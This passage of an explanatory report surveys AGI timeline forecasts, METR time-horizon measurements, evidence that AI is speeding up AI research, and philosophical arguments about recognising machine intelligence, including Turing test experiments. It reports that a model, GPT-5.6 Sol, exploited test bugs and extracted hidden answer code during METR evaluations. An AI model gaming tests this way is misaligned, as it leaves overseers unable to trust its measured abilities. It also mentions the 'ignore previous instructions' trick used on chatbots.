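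LeCun and Marcus used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was possible at all. 80,000 Hours puts their newer estimate at about ten years, citing a 2025 article in which the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that even "long" timelines had become short. That would be around 2035, within the range that Hassabis gave at Davos.

Each year in the *State of AI Report*, the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions and grades those from the previous year. The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition, published on 8 October, reads only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich has no clear way to grade this. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, and this one has no conditions to check.

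Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but falls short because it gets confused, makes things up and is poor at acting independently. He thinks these weaknesses are shrinking fast enough for AI to reach human level near the early end of his range, or sooner if AI speeds up its own development. It could take longer if computing power runs short around 2028 or if AI cannot learn continuously from experience. He leaves the last 25% of his probability for after 2045, mostly in case he is fundamentally wrong.

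He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, so his forecast is not independent evidence. He prefers the later dates given by Eli Lifland, one of the group's members.

In their statements from November and December 2026, leaders sound more excited but give no new dates for AGI. On 21 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI model Claude. Raj (2026) notes in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Musk had already credited it to "super intelligence" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces.

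Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that AI is now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field. He thinks it still needs specialist know-how, experimentation and "plumbing", the technical work of connecting AI to everything else. Closing those gaps could take one year or twenty, and he gave no estimate. On 1 December, Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of that year, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

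### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions?

The effect of a definition is clearest when the same forecaster gives dates for two definitions. Legg puts three to six years between minimal and full AGI. Metaculus users put about three years between their two questions in the latest reading, down from almost six in October 2025. Alexander gives a median of four years between AGI, as he defines it, and AI that clearly outclasses the greatest geniuses in nine fields out of ten. The gap in AI Impacts' survey is 56 years, but no respondent answered both questions.

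Some disagreements disappear when the definitions match. Legg's dates for full AGI, roughly 2031–2034, fall within the 2031–2036 range that Hassabis, an AI company's chief executive, gave at Davos for a similarly demanding standard. Marcus, one of the industry's best-known critics, explicitly shares that standard and agrees with the Davos interview, so he and Hassabis were not far apart on this definition in January 2026.

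Much larger differences remain among people answering the same question. The eight members of Samotsvety shared a definition, met on the same day and discussed the same arguments, but their median years ranged from 2034 to 2060. Sentinel's forecasters were 20 years apart. FutureSearch chose forecasters whose definitions were close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable", although it admits that the match is a stretch for some. The forecasts in its chart still range from 2026 to 2046.

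The same is true of Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute's definition is stricter than his because it requires performance near the top of every profession. We can instead use his date for AI that outclasses the top geniuses, a standard that demands more skill but has narrower coverage. Adding his four-year gap to 2034 puts that date at about 2038, though medians do not add exactly. The panel gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the two forecasts still differ by more than a decade. The panel's requirements on cost and on agreement among its members might account for a few of those years.

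They seem to disagree about how much further AI has to go once it can handle long programming tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but doesn't expect AGI until 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. Alexander follows the same METR measurements and thinks other skills, such as an AI's awareness of its situation, are improving about as fast. If he is right, a twenty-year gap between those milestones is far too long. The panel's dates make more sense if a machine can program all day and still be a long way from doing the work of a good lawyer, manager or scientist.

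## How are dates worked out from trends in computing and capability?

Most calculated dates for AGI come from extending a trend until it reaches a level that the forecaster considers high enough. In 2020 the best-known calculation used computing power. By 2026 most calculations used the length of the programming tasks that AI can finish, and if that trend continues, AI will complete a year-long software project between 2028 and 2031. It is much less clear how close such an AI would be to AGI.

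### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the date on how much computation it might take to train such a system. Nobody could then measure how close AI was to human ability, so she used biology as a guide to that amount and called her estimates "biological anchors".

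She assumed that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Her lowest anchor starts from everything one brain computes in its first thirty years or so, which is about a billion seconds, giving 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, the total computation in the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. It includes them because evolution had to find the brain's design. She gave most weight to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computing as the brain, and used experience with smaller networks to estimate how much computation its training would take.

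Cotra then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, given that chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years, algorithms halve the computing required every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these trends give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. If training needs a million times more computation than today's largest project, or about 20 doublings, somebody could afford it in about 15 years.

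She did this for each anchor, weighted the results by how plausible she found them, and got a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate research would be transformative enough, a lower bar than she had first imagined.

The weak point of the calculation is its estimate of how much computing AGI requires. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, and in the example above, a thousandfold error moves the date by about eight years. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used more than 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-4, which few people considered AGI, so the lowest anchor was evidently too low for the methods of the time. The calculation also assumes that once the computing power is affordable, somebody will know how to build AGI with it.

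### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures AI by the length of its tasks, so it doesn't have to guess at the brain. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

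P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

An AI with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so the two hours is not how long the AI works. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

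| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours, on a later set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

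Most of these figures come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The o3 figure is from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The Mythos Preview figure, which METR published in May 2026, is from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Astra figure is from a news report on that release, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

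The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting point. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months. The original paper gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019 but suggested that the pace might have picked up in 2024. (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly gives the original figure as four months.) In early 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same doubling time for METR's November update.

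The LessWrong post predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly raising the share of their computing that goes into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep rising forever. The November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet. METR says it has seen no sign of the curve levelling off, but the early part of a curve that later flattens looks like exponential growth, so a levelling-off would be hard to predict from the data.

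### From sixteen hours to a working year

Extrapolating a date requires a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. The targets here are a month and a year of full-time work, or about 167 and 2,000 hours. From a starting horizon of 16 hours, reaching the one-month target takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings, and reaching the one-year target takes 7. The table starts from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and repeats the calculation using that model's 80% horizon, which is about 3.1 hours on METR's chart.

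| Starting point | Target | Doublings | At four months per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | A working month | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| 16 hours (50% success) | A working year | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | A working month | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |
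| 3.1 hours (80% success) | A working year | 9.3 | 37 months (May 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |

GPT-6 Astra, released five months after Mythos Preview, allows a first check. Doubling every four months would have raised the horizon to 38 hours by then, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to 26. Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, fits the faster rate. The test isn't clean, because METR had changed its tasks and Mythos Preview's 16 hours was only a lower limit. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it will reach a working month by about April 2027 and a working year by about May 2028.

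The dates look more precise than the measurements behind them. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because, according to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of METR's trend at four months per doubling.

Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. The highest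 is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar for work that nobody checks. If the fitted curve for Mythos Preview passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, it reaches 99% at about four minutes. This is a rough calculation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly, but it expects those horizons to follow a similar trend. If they do, at four months per doubling, AI would need more than two and a half years to become 99% reliable at tasks on which it now succeeds half the time.

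### How well the tasks represent real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the gap is a thousandfold, the fields furthest behind need ten more doublings to catch up, which would take more than three years at one doubling every four months.

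Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed too few people, too many of them from its own circle. He also points to differences from ordinary work that METR acknowledges. For example, none of its tasks involve dealing with another person or AI system, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. These are good reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means 16 hours of ordinary work. They are weaker objections to the trend, since exaggerating every horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged.

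It matters more, then, whether the gap between the tests and real work is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that it is. From figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, he calculates that their systems succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

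OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a somewhat different impression. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

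Two points per month are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 80% figures lie far below the task lengths in the data. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, Naam and METR could both be right if AI is quickly learning to do longer tasks some of the time but becoming reliable much more slowly. In that case, extrapolating from the 50% horizon would give much too early a date for machines that can replace people.

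### The AI Futures Project's automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the "automated coder". An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cites METR's revised set of tasks as one reason.

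At that point AI Futures Project's model depended on time horizons, and nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. In its next update, the group added two other methods and moved its dates slightly earlier. The method it trusts most uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model extends the trend in uplift minus 1.

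Kokotajlo's best guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, that would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

The first of these guesses is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated an uplift of 4 on average, which gives 13 months. In a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey of this kind was little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were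 worded.

The uplift method also has a conceptual problem, which a reader raised in a comment on the update. High uplift can be a poor sign that AI can work alone. If AI does 95% of a programming job instantly and a person does the other 5%, the work goes 20 times faster, but it still can't be finished without the person. The group's full model deals with this by estimating how the share of tasks that AI can do will grow, but that estimate is also a matter of judgement.

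The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing a company sets aside for its customers.

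The three methods give similar dates, which surprised the group and made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement should count for only a little, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted what they already believed. Lifland had also seen what the simple uplift model predicted before he set his own uplift parameters. As a further check, Kokotajlo notes that progress has run at about 75% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

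Lifland expects a later date than the model predicts, because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and because suitable training data may run short. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowers the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates leave out any delay a government might impose.

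An automated coder would come before the group's nearest equivalent to AGI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects automated coders to speed up AI research and so bring that later milestone sooner. If they speed it up only a little, AGI could arrive long after the automated coder, even if the forecast for coding is right.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

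On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement: scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this.

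Working out how much of the speed-up comes from AI is harder. METR's estimate is about 80%, but this is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

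In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If METR's estimate is right, the reported twelvefold gain for individuals corresponds to at most a doubling for the company. This is another reason to be careful with the staff surveys behind AI Futures' estimates of coding uplift.

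The finding has consequences for Anthropic's own rules. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that these set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and that the company said in August it had not reached this. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and considers the acceleration obvious. He also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

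Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks much of this came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their explanation only partly conflicts with METR's, because METR ruled out training compute but not all other spending. It does mean that less of the speed-up can be attributed to AI.

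Tests of AI on research problems give modest results. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, in runs that cost up to $10,000. A human contributor needs around $2,500 in time and computing for each 1%. For its November update, METR asked newer models to design evaluations that its staff could use. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful.

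These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them. OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. Its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involve launching one. The speed-up could therefore stall once researchers have handed over the routine work, unless AI also becomes good at choosing what to work on. Halstead mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched human experts at this, though only on questions whose answers the group could check.

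METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion. The public evidence for acceleration is also weaker than the headline suggests. Zvi notes that, based on released models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The clearest sign of a faster trend is in unreleased models, which outsiders can't yet test.

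## Is intelligence only what people perceive as intelligent?

All the forecasts so far treat AGI as a level of performance that a machine will or won't reach. One argument for "never" starts from a different idea, that a thing is intelligent only if people see it that way. It runs as follows:

1. Human perception settles what counts as intelligent. If people don't perceive something as intelligent, it isn't.
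2. People recognise intelligence by its likeness to their own minds, and they stop seeing it in a machine once they understand how the machine works.
3. Machines will go on differing from human minds, and people will go on finding out how they work.
4. So people may never see a machine as their equal, in which case no machine will ever be their equal.

The conclusion makes one claim about what people will see and another about what machines will be. Some evidence supports the claim about people, but the claim about machines depends on how literally we take the opening premise.

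### Turing's "emotional concept"

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are unlikely to see it as intelligent. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

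Turing illustrated this with chess. A weak player in one room plays against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing moves that somebody carries out by hand. Turing had tried a version of this himself, and reported that the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed asking whether a computer could do well in a game instead of asking whether machines can think. He started with a party game in which an interrogator reads typed answers from a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing extended this to conversation on almost any subject, with a machine taking the man's place. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as he was when the man played. Today's Turing tests usually leave out this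 comparison.

Philosophers disagree about why success in the game should matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes a behaviourist reading, on which thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think, and an inductive one, on which success is evidence that the machine imitates the relevant features of a thinking brain. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, rejects both. She takes "emotional concept" to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing because of how suitable observers would respond to it. Colour is the usual example. On this view a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. The same formula for intelligence would be:

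x is intelligent if and only if suitable observers would judge x intelligent in suitable conditions.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*, argues that this explains the odd design of Turing's game. Turing measured how the interrogator responded. If he had cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a set of problems to solve, with no deception and no human rival.

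But Proudfoot attributes only part of the formula to Turing. Her version of his criterion omits "only if": a computer is intelligent *if* it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, played in the real world. Turing raised the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly at imitating one. He called this objection very strong, but thought it needn't trouble us if a machine did play the game well. On his criterion, then, a machine that people fail to recognise as intelligent might still be intelligent, which the argument for "never" denies.

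Other philosophers read the 1948 remark differently, and *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) answers several of them. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning us to guard against prejudice when we judge machines. If so, the remark is a reason to distrust our perception of intelligence, not to define intelligence by it. Shlomo Danziger thinks that for Turing a machine would be intelligent once society came to see it as intelligent. His reading is the closest to the argument for "never", but it fits badly with Turing's view that using a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think would be "absurd".

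Bernardo Gonçalves objects that a criterion based on people's reactions is subjective and would be useless to anyone trying to build an intelligent machine. Proudfoot replies that judgements that depend on human responses can still be objective, in the sense of free from personal bias, and that an engineer needs some way of knowing when the work has succeeded.

### Who the observers are, and when they judge

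Even if we accept the full formula, intelligence would depend on what suitable observers *would* judge in suitable conditions, and actual people may never be in that position. A tomato in a dark cellar is still red, and a machine could likewise be intelligent even if everyone denied it because they were prejudiced or had never seen what it could do.

The important question is then who counts as a suitable observer. Under Turing's rules, observers can't use knowledge of how the machine works, which is what leads people to stop calling it intelligent. His interrogators are average people, not experts on machines. In a 1952 radio discussion, his colleague Max Newman added, with Turing's agreement, that they may not "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. By these rules, someone who stops calling a machine intelligent after reading its program is like someone judging a tomato's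 colour under blue light. A defender of the argument can reply that learning more about a thing usually makes a person a better judge of it, which is probably the hardest point in the dispute.

It also matters when the observers live. We could judge intelligence by what people today perceive as intelligent, or let each generation apply its own standard. Some philosophers take the first approach to colour. They tie "red" to the eyesight people actually have, so tomatoes would still be red if everyone's eyes changed.

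Suppose the best machine scores 10 on some scale of ability and gains one point a year, and today's observers require 15. If their standard stays fixed, the machine will qualify in five years. If they raise it by r points a year, the gap closes at a rate of only 1 − r, so

years until the machine qualifies = 5 ÷ (1 − r)

for any r below 1. With r = 0.5 it takes ten years, and with r = 0.9 it takes fifty. If r is 1 or more, the machine never qualifies, however good it becomes. A drifting standard therefore isn't enough for "never". People would have to raise it at least as fast as machines improve, and keep doing so for ever.

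Once a machine can do everything that people can do, it is hard to argue from ability alone that it isn't intelligent, because any higher standard would also disqualify people. Anyone who still withheld the label would have to object to something else, most likely how the machine works.

### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

People have raised their standards for what counts as intelligence in the past. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect, in her 1979 history of AI, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In the 1952 discussion, Turing predicted that people would admit a machine could do something and then refuse to call it thinking. He thought we would react to ourselves in the same way, because what a brain does looks like "unimaginative donkey-work" once we can see cause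 and effect at work in it.

Chess is the best-known case. In the 1940s it was a model of intellectual activity, which is why Turing used it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Proudfoot connects the remark with 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but the article she cites appeared in February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov and lost the match.

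Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* lists later cases. Programs overtook people at classifying images in 2015 and beat the best players of Go, a more complex game than chess, by 2017. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. None of this persuaded most people that machines had humanlike intelligence, though a friend of the article's author suggests that today's systems would have persuaded people in 1995. Hofstadter himself has argued that we dismiss such abilities as mere mechanism to keep humans distinct.

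This may be too harsh. People once assumed that only a broadly intelligent being could play chess at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue did it by searching enormous numbers of moves, and it could do little else. People who concluded from this that chess is a poor test of general intelligence had learned something. The same reasoning is less convincing for a system that writes software, drafts contracts and explains physics, because its abilities aren't limited to one narrow task.

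People also make the opposite mistake of seeing a mind in a simple program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. Some users credited it with human qualities, and this tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. Playing the paper machine had given Turing "a definite feeling" of competing with something alive. Melanie Mitchell thinks the field's vocabulary also affects how people see machines. She told Scientific American that some of the scientists at the 1956 workshop where AI research began wanted to call their subject "complex information processing".

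So people misjudge intelligence in both directions, and the argument for "never" accounts for only one. Turing's game partly corrects for the ELIZA effect because the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so a general readiness to see minds should help both about equally. Proudfoot adds that in the early years of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, interrogators were so anxious not to be fooled that they would rather mistake a human for a machine than the reverse.

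### A machine passes the Turing test

GPT-4.5's 73% score, mentioned earlier, comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with two "witnesses", one human and one machine, on a split screen, and then decided which was human. Participants played eight rounds, sometimes as interrogator and sometimes as witness, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

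Some of the language models received only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know very much. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. A score of 50% means the interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the person.

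| Machine | All games judged human | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing's 1950 threshold was lower than 50%. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so the machine would fool at least 30%. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both exceeded 30% overall, though not among the undergraduates.

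Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, which is not what Turing had in mind. Choosing the witness who didn't know something was among the more reliable ways of finding the human, so a machine that knows a great deal has to hide it to pass. As Jones and Bergen conclude, the test mainly measures how human a machine seems.

This result supports the claim that people judge other minds by their likeness to human ones, but counts against the claim that machines will always fail by that standard, since GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the human witnesses did. Jones and Bergen did not ask whether the witnesses seemed intelligent, so the experiment is only an indirect test of Proudfoot's criterion.

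ELIZA's 23% is less alarming than it looks. Some interrogators may have been careless, but many picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, not because it seemed intelligent. They expected AI to be polite and helpful, which nobody would have expected in the 1960s.

More demanding conditions might change the result. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

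### The claim that human-level AI is already here

People don't always withhold the label from machines, since some already say that AGI exists. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said so, and four academics argued the same in *Nature* in February 2026: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

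According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for increasingly strong evidence, as we do with people, rather than relying on a single test. They divide this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the middle is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think current language models have reached the lower two, and that it would be unfair to demand the top one because hardly any humans reach it.

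They give similar answers to other objections. Language models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories and biases too. Models also need far more examples than a child does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article with comments from philosophers, includes their reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. On this view, the demand for perfect reliability comes mostly from companies that want profitable products.

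Some of these answers are weak. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't set their own goals, but reply that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. Conner points out that this asserts what they need to show. The choice of definition also matters because most of the forecasts are about whether a system could hold down a job, and one that never starts anything unprompted might count as intelligent and still be unable to do that.

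In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and machines by the same outward signs. Vannacci argues that we built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. This mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for people. Vannacci accepts that AGI may be possible, but would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

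It is hard to see how any machine could meet this requirement. Everything a computer does results from its mechanism, so the better its engineers understood it, the less intelligent it would count as being. The same would apply to humans if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. Vannacci can say that humans are exempt because we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case, but the requirement then turns the AI effect from a psychological habit into a rule that nobody has to accept. Knowing that a model predicts text is also far from enough to explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

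### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass a Turing test of that length just by looking up replies. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent, because how the behaviour is produced also matters.

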